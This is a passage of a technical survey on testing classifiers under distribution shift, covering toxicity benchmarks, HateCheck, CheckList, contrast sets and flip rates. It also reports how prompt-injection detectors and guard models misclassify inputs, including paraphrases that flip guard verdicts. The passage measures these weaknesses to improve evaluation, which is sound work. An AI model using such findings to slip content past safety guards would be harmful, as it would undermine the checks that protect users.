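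Recht and colleagues had already described a simple model that would produce such a line. Give each image a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill *s*, and let the classifier be right with probability Φ(*s* − τ). If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

The probit of accuracy is therefore a linear function of skill on any test set, so the probits for two test sets are linear functions of each other. Suppose σ is 1 on both sets and the new items are harder by 0.5 on average. Every classifier then loses 0.5/√2, or 0.35, on the probit scale. A classifier that scores 95% on the old set drops to 90%, and one that scores 80% drops to 69%. The stronger classifier loses fewer points, so it looks more robust, although the new items are harder by the same amount for both.

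When this pattern holds, a platform could use the old test set to choose the better of two classifiers, but not to forecast how many mistakes it will make. The choice is only safe if the candidates' scores differ clearly. In the study by Recht and colleagues, the ImageNet line spans models that scored from 21% to 83% on the old set, but the order is less certain near the top. The best model on the old set came third on the new one and the fourth came first, though both scored 72.2% on the new set.

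### When the ranking changes

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images in which models must detect tumours. Its second test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained after the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model, so the variation between random seeds that D'Amour and colleagues had described does not fully explain it.

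Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) compared over 500 models on three real-world tasks in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*. They also found that accuracy on familiar data and robustness to new data were largely independent, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to one dataset.

Models that score better on the old test set sometimes score worse on the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows this with pictures of digits whose colour predicts the label well in the training data and the old test set, but less well in the new test set. With correct training labels, models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one. This relation reversed when some training labels were wrong and the models trained until they had memorised those labels. Stopping the training earlier restored the usual pattern. Coloured digits are an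 artificial case, but datasets of abusive posts can also combine doubtful labels with words that, like the colours, strongly predict the label.

Many studies find a rising line between old and new scores, which is puzzling if models often rely on shortcuts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude that many popular benchmarks lack the shifts that would make a shortcut harmful, so the rising line is partly a product of how people chose the test sets. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* uses the familiar example of a model that recognises cows by the grass. A new test set exposes this shortcut only if it breaks the link between animal and background.

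Pooling all the items in a test set into one score can also hide a failure on some of them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched new test sets for subsets on which models with better scores on the old test set no longer tended to do better, and found some in several widely used benchmarks. Such a flexible search might find a few by chance, but the researchers describe the subsets as semantically coherent, which would be surprising if they were only noise. In moderation, the equivalent would be a new classifier that beats its predecessor on fresh posts overall but does worse on posts about one group.

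A good result on one new test set may not carry over to the next either. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compares scores on several new test sets for the same task, after removing the part of each score that a model's ordinary held-out score predicts. No clear pattern remained for the language model OLMo2 when it had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Whether two test sets gave consistent results could also depend on the model being tested.

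*ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled items from its outputs alone. The methods failed on datasets in which strong spurious correlations define the groups. On a dataset split without such correlations, the same kind of method ranked the models fairly well. The estimates are therefore least reliable on data with strong spurious correlations, where developers most need a warning.

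### Toxicity and safety classifiers

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) present BOSS, a collection of test sets for language models, in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. For toxicity detection, they trained the language model T5 on Civil Comments, a large set of public comments from a commenting platform, and tested it on three other sets.

| Test set | Content | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
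| Civil Comments | Held-out comments from the same source | 87.2% |
| AdvCivil | Civil Comments altered by an automated attack | 57.5% |
| Implicit Hate | Tweets with explicit and veiled toxicity | 63.8% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written statements about 13 minority groups | 68.8% |

Another table in the paper gives 88.6%, 50.7%, 62.3% and 65.7% for what should be the same baseline, so a difference of a few points means little. The drops are much larger, but hard to interpret because the sets seem to have very different shares of toxic items.

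Two other models' scores in the study suggest what those shares are. T0-3B, without further training, was right on 10.6% of Civil Comments and 80.9% of AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, given a few examples in its prompt, was right on 89.7% and 20.2%. If about a tenth of Civil Comments and four fifths of AdvCivil are toxic, a model that flags nearly everything would score about the same as T0-3B, and one that flags nearly nothing would score about the same as LLaMA-7B. With those shares, a classifier with a recall of 49% and a false-positive rate of 8.6% on both sets would be right on 87% of Civil Comments and 57% of AdvCivil. The class mix could therefore account for the whole drop on AdvCivil. The attack probably lowered recall too, but accuracy alone isn't enough to confirm that.

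The same doubt applies to another of the paper's results. Yuan and colleagues found that scores on old and new toxicity sets generally rose together, but models that scored higher on Civil Comments scored lower on AdvCivil. They suspect that the models with higher Civil Comments scores relied more on shortcuts, which the attack removed. But a model that flags nothing would be more accurate on Civil Comments and less accurate on AdvCivil than one that flags everything, even if neither had learned any shortcut.

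Rankings changed between the toxicity sets too. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, given only instructions, was well behind the trained T5 on Civil Comments, with 76.1%. It was ahead on ToxiGen, with 72.8%, and behind again on Implicit Hate, with 52.7%. A platform that chose T5 for its Civil Comments score would have had the better classifier for Implicit Hate but the worse one for ToxiGen. These models are now old, but platforms can still choose between a small specialised classifier and a general language model.

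False-positive rates do not depend on the class mix. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data but wrongly blocked about a third of the harmless security-related prompts taken from public collections. For the detectors the researchers trained themselves, no threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on these prompts.

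Extra training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts that the researchers had curated in the same style, but most of the false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. A developer who tested only on the curated prompts would have thought the problem was solved. Shire and Kim chose their harmless prompts to provoke errors, so the false-alarm rate of one third is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic.

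The steepest drop in a recent competition comes from PAN, a series of shared tasks in text analysis. In its 2026 safety task, a system reads a user's request and an AI model's step-by-step reasoning and decides whether the reasoning is safe. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, reports that a classifier based on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 0.834 in validation but 0.448 on the official test. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if both classes were equally common.

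The reasoning in the training data was 8,000 to 12,000 characters long and in a single language, while the reasoning in the test data averaged 424 characters and covered more than 15 languages. Because length and language changed together, the result doesn't show which of them hurt performance.

A related task, distinguishing human solutions from AI ones, shows more clearly how a cue can disappear. All the training items were about mathematics, while 84% of the test items were about other subjects. One feature recorded whether a solution had a particular heading before its final answer, which was true of 93.6% of the training items and none of the test items. A classifier based on such features scored 0.97 in validation and 0.69 on the test.

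Condrey also claims that validation and test scores in the safety task were inversely related, but the paper's results don't support this. Four methods have both scores, and the best two in validation were still the best two on the test, in reverse order. The paper states that XLM-RoBERTa had the lowest test score, but two other methods scored lower, at 0.362 and 0.350. Condrey's final entry combined several judgments by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and scored 0.66, which placed third among seven teams. The winner scored 0.75. The test was difficult, but general language models did better on it than the classifiers trained for the task.

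### Possible causes of a drop

A score may fall on a new test set because the new items contain words, formats or topics that the model has not learned. A developer can check this by adding some of the new items to the training data and testing on the rest. If accuracy recovers, the model mainly lacked exposure to such items. Recht and colleagues tried this with part of a new test set, and lack of exposure did not explain the drop they had found.

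The new items may instead be harder. Having people label both sets without seeing the official answers gives some indication of whether they are. In a small experiment with CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on old and new images, even on those that were hardest for models, so the new images seem to have been harder only for the models. If people had also done worse on the new images, the drop in the models' scores would have been less clear evidence of a particular weakness in the models.

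The two sets may also follow different labelling rules, as the two platforms with identical posts did in the previous section. To guard against this, Recht and colleagues mixed at least six original images into every task for their new annotators, so the same people judged old and new items under the same instructions. A moderation team can do the same with old posts. If the annotators now label many of those posts differently, part of the drop in score comes from the labels.

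Finally, the old score may have been too high because test items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. This is called contamination. It is a particular concern for language models trained on large amounts of web text, since public test sets are often on the web too. Yuan and colleagues note that it is unclear which datasets are new to such models. They count as safely new only data published after the model's training data were collected. But newer posts also cover newer topics, so a lower score on them may be due to the topics rather than to contamination.

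Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reports that the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections and 33.8% of 145 new ones. The gap doesn't establish contamination, as Young acknowledges, because the new prompts were harder and only 10 of them were harmless, compared with about 500 of the 1,300 public ones. The share of harmless prompts probably explains little of the gap, since the model correctly classified 82.0% of all harmful prompts and 91.2% of all harmless ones, but the difficulty could explain a lot. The rows of the paper's dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445.

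A better test of contamination would compare public items with new ones that match them in difficulty, labelling rules and class mix. It would also include models trained before the public items appeared. Those models can't have seen the items, so if their scores drop as much on the new set as later models' scores do, contamination is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

### Poorly chosen test sets

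Some researchers object that many supposedly out-of-distribution test sets are badly chosen, so results on them reveal little about robustness. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, collected the pairs of training and test sets used in 177 papers and kept 101 of them. They trained 19 language models of different sizes. On 14 pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on the ordinary test set and lost no more than three points on the new source. Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers are unlikely to learn much about robustness from further work on these pairs.

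Yuan and colleagues make a similar complaint about tests of sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Researchers often train on one set of film reviews and test on another, but the two popular sets are among the most similar of the pairs they compared, according to an automatic measure of meaning. When Yuan and colleagues trained T5 on Amazon product reviews instead, it scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb film reviews. The IMDb set is easier because it has no neutral reviews. The same classifier scored 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes sentences written to fool models.

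Image research has the same problem. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the sources in standard benchmarks are not well separated. It also finds that CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, does well on these benchmarks without further training, perhaps partly because of contamination.

These criticisms are fair, and they especially weaken reassuring results. A classifier's steady score on a near copy of its old test set shows very little. But the criticisms don't explain away the failures. Gupta and colleagues found large drops on many of the other pairs, including almost all of those for checking claims and recognising paraphrases. Among models with at least 85% accuracy on the ordinary test, the highest result on one set of deceptively similar questions was 50.9%.

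In their proposed remedy, Yuan and colleagues prefer, for each type of text, the dataset on which a trained model loses the most accuracy. This keeps the benchmark difficult but guarantees large drops, so the average drop on BOSS does not estimate how much accuracy a classifier loses when it moves to a typical new source. Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to state which kind of change a test set represents, which seems the better starting point. A platform that wants to use a classifier built for newspaper comments on short messages should test it on a representative sample of those messages, labelled under the platform's own rules, even if they turn out to be easy.

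## Functional tests written case by case

When a model does worse on a new test set, the cause is often hard to identify because topics, wording, length and labels have all changed together. A functional test checks one ability at a time. The tester names the ability, writes short cases with clear right answers, and reports the share the model gets right. The method comes from software engineering, where testers feed a program chosen inputs and compare its outputs with what they expect. It doesn't require knowing how the program works inside, so it can also be used on a commercial model whose training data are secret.

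### CheckList

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into CheckList, a general procedure for testing language models. The tester draws up a table with a row for each ability, such as handling negation, typing errors or the order of events, and a column for each of three types of test. They then try to fill as many cells as possible.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. For example, a model that classifies text as positive or negative should not label "The food is not poor" negative. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a city in a complaint about an airline, and checks that the model's prediction stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet, for example, should not make the model's score more positive.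 Invariance and directional expectation tests also work on unlabelled text, because they only compare a model's predictions before and after an edit.

Templates make test cases faster to write. The pattern "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" gives 1,000 sentences if the tester supplies 5 negations, 10 verbs and 20 things. CheckList's software can also use a language model to suggest words for the gaps.

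In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. Google's service failed on 54.2% of cases like "The food is not poor". When the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three commercial services failed on 90% to 100% of cases. BERT failed on 84.8% of these cases and RoBERTa on 7.2%, even though the two had similar accuracy on ordinary validation items containing a negation (91.5% and 93.9%). Those items probably contain other clues to the answer, so a model can often get them right without handling the negation correctly.

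Eighteen people with experience in language technology spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth investigating. Those who had CheckList's list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had the templates found 6.2. The groups had only six people each, but most of the benefit seems to come from the list, which reminds testers of things they would not otherwise think of. A Microsoft team that already had its own tests for negation also found many previously unknown bugs in its service during a five-hour CheckList session.

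### The construction of HateCheck

HateCheck applies the first of CheckList's test types to hate speech. To design it, Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 people from 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. Few of the interviewees had a technical background, but most had been targets of online hate. The researchers asked them what moderation systems get wrong and what an ideal system could do. They drew up a list of 59 abilities from the answers and a review of earlier research, then kept the 29 they could test with single English texts whose label was not in dispute.

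Eighteen of the tests contain hateful cases, such as threats, slurs, hate phrased as a question and hate in altered spelling. The other 11 contain harmless cases that resemble hateful ones. The researchers made each harmless case by changing a hateful one as little as possible. For example, a sentence expressing hatred of immigrants became "I love immigrants". A model that reacts only to the mention of a group will get one of the two sentences wrong.

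The researchers wrote 406 cases individually and generated 3,495 from 460 templates. Most templates have a blank for a group's name, which they filled with "women", "trans people", "gay people", "Black people", "disabled people", "Muslims" and "immigrants". The average case is about nine words long. Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, five per case. Their agreement was almost perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

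The researchers removed 22 disputed cases. They also removed every other case from the same templates, so that HateCheck would still have the same number of cases about each group. That left 3,728 of the original 3,901 cases, with 2,563 hateful and 1,165 harmless.

### Four classifiers from 2020 and 2021

Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT classifiers and two commercial services, Perspective and Two Hat's moderation tool SiftNinja. In the table, BERT A was trained on about 25,000 tweets and BERT B on about 100,000. BERT A's held-out results appear in the first section. The table shows the percentage of cases each model got right, and the altered spelling row combines five tests.

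| Test | Right label | BERT A | BERT B | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hateful statement | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Hate that negates a positive statement | Hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Quoted hate that the author condemns | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Slurs used as attacks | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
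| Altered spelling | Hateful | 56.7 | 47.1 | 76.4 | 13.3 |
| All HateCheck cases | | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |
| Held-out tweets | | 91.5 | 92.9 | – | – |

SiftNinja flagged only 9.0% of all hateful cases, so it was bound to do well on harmless ones, including those that negate hate. Perspective, by contrast, flagged nearly every sentence in both negation tests. If a model flags the same share of hateful and harmless sentences, its scores on the two add up to 100%. For the two negation tests, the sums are 98%, 73%, 100% and 99%, so none of the four models showed any sign of telling the two kinds apart. The sums for the two slur tests are no better, at 100%, 74%, 94% and 69%. For swearing, however, the sums for the BERT classifiers and Perspective are between 173% and 198%, because these models flagged most hateful swearing and left harmless swearing alone.

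Even the result of a single test can be misleading. BERT A was right on 32 of the 81 cases with reclaimed slurs, or 39.5%. All 32 were among the 34 cases that used either of two slurs, and it was wrong on all 47 cases that used one of three others. Its answers seem to depend on which slur a case contains, so the 39.5% doesn't measure how often it recognises reclaimed use.

The templates repeat the same sentences with different group names, so they also allow comparison between groups. BERT A correctly classified 34.9% of the templated cases about women and 69% to 74% of those about any other group. BERT B did worst on cases about disabled people, getting 37.1% right. Perspective was right about 80% of the time for every group.

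The gap between the last two rows of the table is partly due to the class mix, since 69% of HateCheck's cases are hateful, compared with about 6% of BERT A's tweets. If BERT A had kept the recall and false-positive rate it had on held-out tweets, it would have scored 73% on HateCheck. About two thirds of its 28-point drop therefore comes from the class mix and a third from higher error rates, so the results on individual tests are more informative than the total score.

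### Ten more languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native speakers with experience in hate speech research adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally. German templates needed separate forms for gender, number and grammatical case. The targeted groups also vary by language, and the Hindi cases include lower-caste people. The researchers dropped the tests of reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of these languages, and added spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. The full set has 36,582 cases, with 25 to 27 tests per language.

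Three annotators judged each case, and they disagreed more than the annotators of the English version. The language experts reviewed the disagreements and concluded that most came from annotators who had not followed the guidelines, so the researchers kept every case. They published the individual judgments so other teams can filter the cases more strictly.

The researchers then trained XLM-T, a multilingual model, on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. Its macro F1 on held-out tweets was 84.7 for Spanish, 76.3 for Italian and 73.3 for Portuguese. On the functional tests it was 69.5, 69.6 and 68.5. The model therefore scored 11 points higher in Spanish than in Portuguese on held-out tweets, but only one point higher on the functional tests.

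In the seven languages without hate speech training data, macro F1 ranged from 58.1 in Hindi to 71.5 in Mandarin. These scores are not strictly comparable because the test cases differ between languages, but some weaknesses appeared in every language. The model correctly classified only 10.0% of negated hate in Hindi and 43.6% in Mandarin, its best result on that test. It flagged too much in Hindi and Arabic and too little in Spanish and Polish, so a single threshold would not suit all ten languages.

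Other teams have continued this work. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), which uses Hindi as its base language, takes 28 tests from HateCheck and adds six for multilingual content. All the models tested did very poorly on the six new tests. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers languages of Southeast Asia, including Vietnamese and Malay.

### Results for current language models

Language models have improved more on some HateCheck tests than on others. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Llama-3 misclassified 37% of negated hate, compared with 87% for BERT A, but it did even worse than BERT A on quoted hate.

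The four models that Wang and Song tested did far better overall, but one of BERT A's weaknesses remained in a milder form. Wang and Song compared how often each model missed the hate in the 325 hateful templates that HateCheck repeats for all seven groups. Hy4 Preview missed it 8.3 percentage points more often when the sentence was about women than when the same sentence was about other groups. For DeepSeek Flash the difference was 4.4 points, and for the other two models it was much smaller.

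Wang and Song also asked the models to explain their verdicts. For 22 of 30 templates on which Hy4 Preview missed hate against women, it described the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group. Yet it described the same sentence about at least one other group as an attack on people for a protected characteristic. Such explanations may not reveal what caused the verdicts, but the difference in error rates doesn't depend on them. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not close the gap, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic.

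Some of the remaining errors may reflect HateCheck's definition of hate rather than poor classification. All four models were wrong on the same case 9.5 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. These shared errors were concentrated in abuse of individuals, which HateCheck labels non-hateful if it has nothing to do with a protected group. The models apparently apply a broader definition of hate, and some platforms would also count such abuse as hateful.

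In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) compared HateCheck with three other English datasets and gave the models each dataset's documented definition of hate, or a close substitute. The table shows the macro F1 of four models.

| Model | HateCheck | Texts written to fool classifiers | Posts from Twitter and Gab | Comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
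| GPT-6 Sol | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.776 | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.974 | 0.858 | 0.677 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.782 | 0.674 | 0.688 | 0.719 |
| Decider | 0.730 | 0.586 | 0.677 | 0.801 |

Decider, a small model trained to choose between given answers, has the lowest HateCheck score of the four and the highest score on the comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. So a near-perfect HateCheck score doesn't guarantee close agreement with annotators on real comments. Decider isn't necessarily the better moderator, though, because about three people judged each of those comments, and a model can disagree with them for good reasons.

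HateCheck barely separates the best models now, but it still identifies weak ones. BART, an older model that Paschalides and colleagues used as a baseline, scored 0.407, the same as a program that flagged every case would.

### Are the cases too simple?

*GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) criticises HateCheck's sentences as generic and simpler than the language people use online. HateCheck's templates also repeat the same accusation for every group, although real hate against immigrants, for instance, has different themes from hate against trans people. Jin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write new cases for all of HateCheck's tests except those for altered spelling. A second language model then checked whether each case had the intended properties, such as containing a negation, and 4,731 of 5,874 cases passed.

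The new cases repeat fewer phrases than HateCheck's, and their wording is more predictable to GPT-2, an older language model. Jin and colleagues take this predictability as a sign of natural language, but it is weak evidence, because one language model's polished prose may well be predictable to another whether or not anyone on social media writes that way.

They then tested HateBERT, a hate speech classifier based on BERT, on both sets. It did worse on the new cases in 13 tests, better in 8 and about the same in 3. The new cases were harder in 10 of the 13 tests of hateful content, probably because many of them contain no slurs or swear words. HateBERT was more than 90% accurate on most of HateCheck's tests of open hostility, so testing on HateCheck alone would have overstated its ability to detect hate in politer language. The harmless cases were mostly easier in the new set.

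Part of this pattern looks like a threshold effect. HateBERT generally gave higher hate scores to HateCheck's sentences than to those in the new set. Harmless sentences averaged 0.63 in HateCheck and 0.36 in the new set. A higher threshold would have reduced HateBERT's errors on HateCheck's harmless sentences but made it miss even more of the hateful ones in the new set.

The more varied cases are also less reliable. Crowd workers checked a sample and agreed with the intended label for 92.7% of the cases that had passed the filter, so a model could be marked wrong on several percent of them when its answer was right. An expert found that 88.6% tested the intended ability. GPT-3.5 had particular trouble writing cases with reclaimed slurs. One of its attempts was "I love being a proud trans individual!", which contains no slur.

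### Training on the tests

A developer who finds a weakness may be tempted to train the model on the test cases. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) tried this in *Checking HateCheck* with BERT classifiers that they had first trained on the same two collections of tweets as BERT A and BERT B. Each time, they held back one of the 29 HateCheck tests, all cases about one group, or one of the 11 classes of related tests, such as the two negation tests. They then trained the classifiers further on about half of the remaining cases.

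The extra training improved accuracy on the held-back tests and groups, but accuracy did not change significantly when the researchers held back a whole class. The improvement carried over to closely related tests but not to different ones. The classifiers' macro F1 on ordinary held-out tweets fell.

After extra training on HateCheck cases, the probability a classifier gave to the correct label for one harmless tweet, a request for a scholarship in an unusual spelling, fell from 98.5% to 1.4%. In HateCheck, altered spelling occurs only in hateful cases, so the classifier had probably learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of hate. The lack of harmless cases with altered spelling also weakens HateCheck as a test, since a model that flags everything with odd spelling would pass all five spelling tests. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) found that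 training on ordinary examples and test cases together reduces the loss of general performance.

These results suggest that if current language models saw some of HateCheck's cases during training, their high 2026 scores may partly reflect gains on those and related cases, without a similar gain on ordinary posts.

### What a test result proves

Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on a functional test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. The evidence can also be weaker than the number of cases suggests. HateCheck's test of negated hate has 133 cases, but these appear to be 19 sentences, each repeated for seven groups. The researchers wrote these sentences themselves, but even if the 19 were a random sample of such sentences, a model that got them all right could still fail on up to about 15% of others. HateCheck also leaves out images, earlier posts in a conversation,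 and sentences that combine several difficulties.

A failed test is much stronger evidence, if its labels match the rules the model is supposed to apply. But it does not show why the model failed. BERT A correctly classified 20.6% of neutral sentences that mention a protected group and BERT B 58.7%, although both have the same architecture. Much of that difference probably comes from the training data, but a functional test can't confirm it.

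A failure matters more when users often write sentences like those in the failed test, so a platform has to choose and weight tests to fit its own posts and rules. Writing the tests doesn't have to take long. In the CheckList study, participants who had the list of abilities to test and the templates wrote an average of 13.5 tests in two hours.

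## Rewording an item while keeping its meaning

CheckList's invariance tests are simple paired experiments. The tester edits an item and compares the verdicts on the original and the edited copy, using the same model, instructions and threshold for both. The two versions differ only in the edit, whereas an old and a new test set can differ in many ways. If verdicts change more often than chance would explain, the edits are responsible.

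A paraphrase, a typing error or a switch from formal to casual language should not normally change an item's label. Adding "not" to a sentence is just as small an edit, but it can reverse the correct label. A tester needs both kinds of edit, because a model that never flagged anything would pass every test in which the label should stay the same.

### Small edits that change the right answer

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked dataset makers to edit some of their own test items by hand. The edited version keeps most of the original wording but usually has a different label. For example, one editor turned a negative film review into a positive one by replacing a few phrases. The edited versions of an item form its contrast set. An adversarial example, by contrast, changes the model's output while the correct label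 stays the same. Gardner and colleagues also advise editors not to look at a model's outputs while they work, so that the set does not target one model's quirks.

They made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. The table shows three of the ten datasets. Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model got the original and every edited version right.

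| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Does a sentence describe two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

BERT misclassified 6.2% of the original film reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones. These add up to 22.0%, close to the 22.2% of pairs in which it made at least one mistake. It therefore rarely got both versions wrong, and in nearly every failed pair it gave them the same label. This assumes that its score on the full test set also holds for the 488 reviews that the researchers edited. People did about equally well on the original and edited reviews (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited ones were not simply harder.

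Outside moderation, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tried several kinds of edit on medical exam questions that come with an image. They selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, when guessing would have given 20%. Shuffling the answer options, which shouldn't matter, lowered the score without the image to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions, and raised the score with the image to 70.9%, a difference of eight. The researchers say the gains may be chance.

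Gu and colleagues also replaced the images of 40 questions with ones that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. If GPT-5 had repeated all its old answers, it would have been right on at most 16.7% of the altered questions, so it must have switched to the new correct answer at least a third of the time. The researchers' conclusion that the models failed to revise their answers is therefore too strong. Some of the new images may also have been harder to read, as the researchers acknowledge.

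### Flip rate and placebo edits

For edits that should leave the label alone, the usual measure is the flip rate, the share of items on which the verdict changes:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[f(x_i) \neq f(x_i')]$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is an original item, *x<sub>i</sub>′* is its edited version, and the bracket is 1 if the model *f* treats them differently and 0 otherwise. The flip rate can reveal instability that doesn't show up in accuracy, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy score. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), paraphrasing English multiple-choice items made 149 right answers wrong and 102 wrong answers right. Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, although roughly one answer in ten had changed between right and wrong.

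Some of these flips would have happened without any edit, because many language models give varying answers to the same prompt. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers to identical prompts sent days or weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, but a model called Luna repeated its answer only 85.6% of the time. A paraphrase test of Luna could therefore show a flip rate of about 14% even if the wording had no effect.

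Repeated runs on unedited items measure this noise. A placebo edit also captures the effect of text changes that no reader would care about. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, added a space at the end of the text and reduced double spaces to single ones. They then subtracted the placebo's flip rate from the real edit's flip rate.

Suppose a guard model changes its verdict on 6% of items after a paraphrase and on 4% after a placebo. The paraphrase then accounts for about 2 points. With 1,000 items, that is 60 flips against 40, but we cannot identify which 20 of the 60 were due to the wording. If the flips after the two edits are independent, the standard error of the difference is √((0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 1,000), or just under one point, so the 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 4 points. With 200 items, the margin would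 be ±4.3 points, and we could not distinguish the effect from zero.

The right placebo depends on what is being measured. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. With the gender unchanged, rewording a single sentence altered the answer on 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. Measuring the effect of gender therefore requires a paraphrase as the placebo, not just repeated runs. In another of the paper's experiments, 14 of 24 comparisons exceeded a model's random variation, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

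The placebo should also change about as much text as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of reworded text from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of Llama-3.1-8B on one medical decision rose from 6% to 14%.

A low flip rate can hide a systematic effect. If an edit moves a score from 0.95 to 0.85 and the threshold is 0.5, the verdict stays the same. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher for gender swaps than for paraphrases, but changing a biography from male to female consistently made "professor" a little less likely. In moderation, a similar shift could change the verdict on a borderline post.

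### Paraphrasing the text that a guard model judges

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, applied the paired design to three families of guard models, each in a larger and a smaller version. These guards give an AI model's response a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be safe. The researchers used Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, to respond to prompts from the ToxiGen collection and then write several paraphrases of each response. They used the same model to check whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and discarded those that failed.

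They also wrote sets of differently worded refusals by hand. Llama Guard 3 8B correctly gave most of these average safety scores above 0.95. But its score for one harmless suggestion to talk about something else differed from its score for a standard refusal by as much as 0.99, depending on the prompt, which is enough to reverse the verdict.

The table shows how often at least one machine-written paraphrase of a response got a different verdict from the original. It groups responses by the guard's original score into unsafe (0.25 or below), ambiguous, and safe (0.75 or above). The last two columns show the effect of the extra training described below.

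| Guard model | Flips, unsafe | Flips, ambiguous | Flips, safe | Average flips, before and after training | Accuracy, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.3% | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.8% | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.1% | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
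| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.8% | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.6% | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
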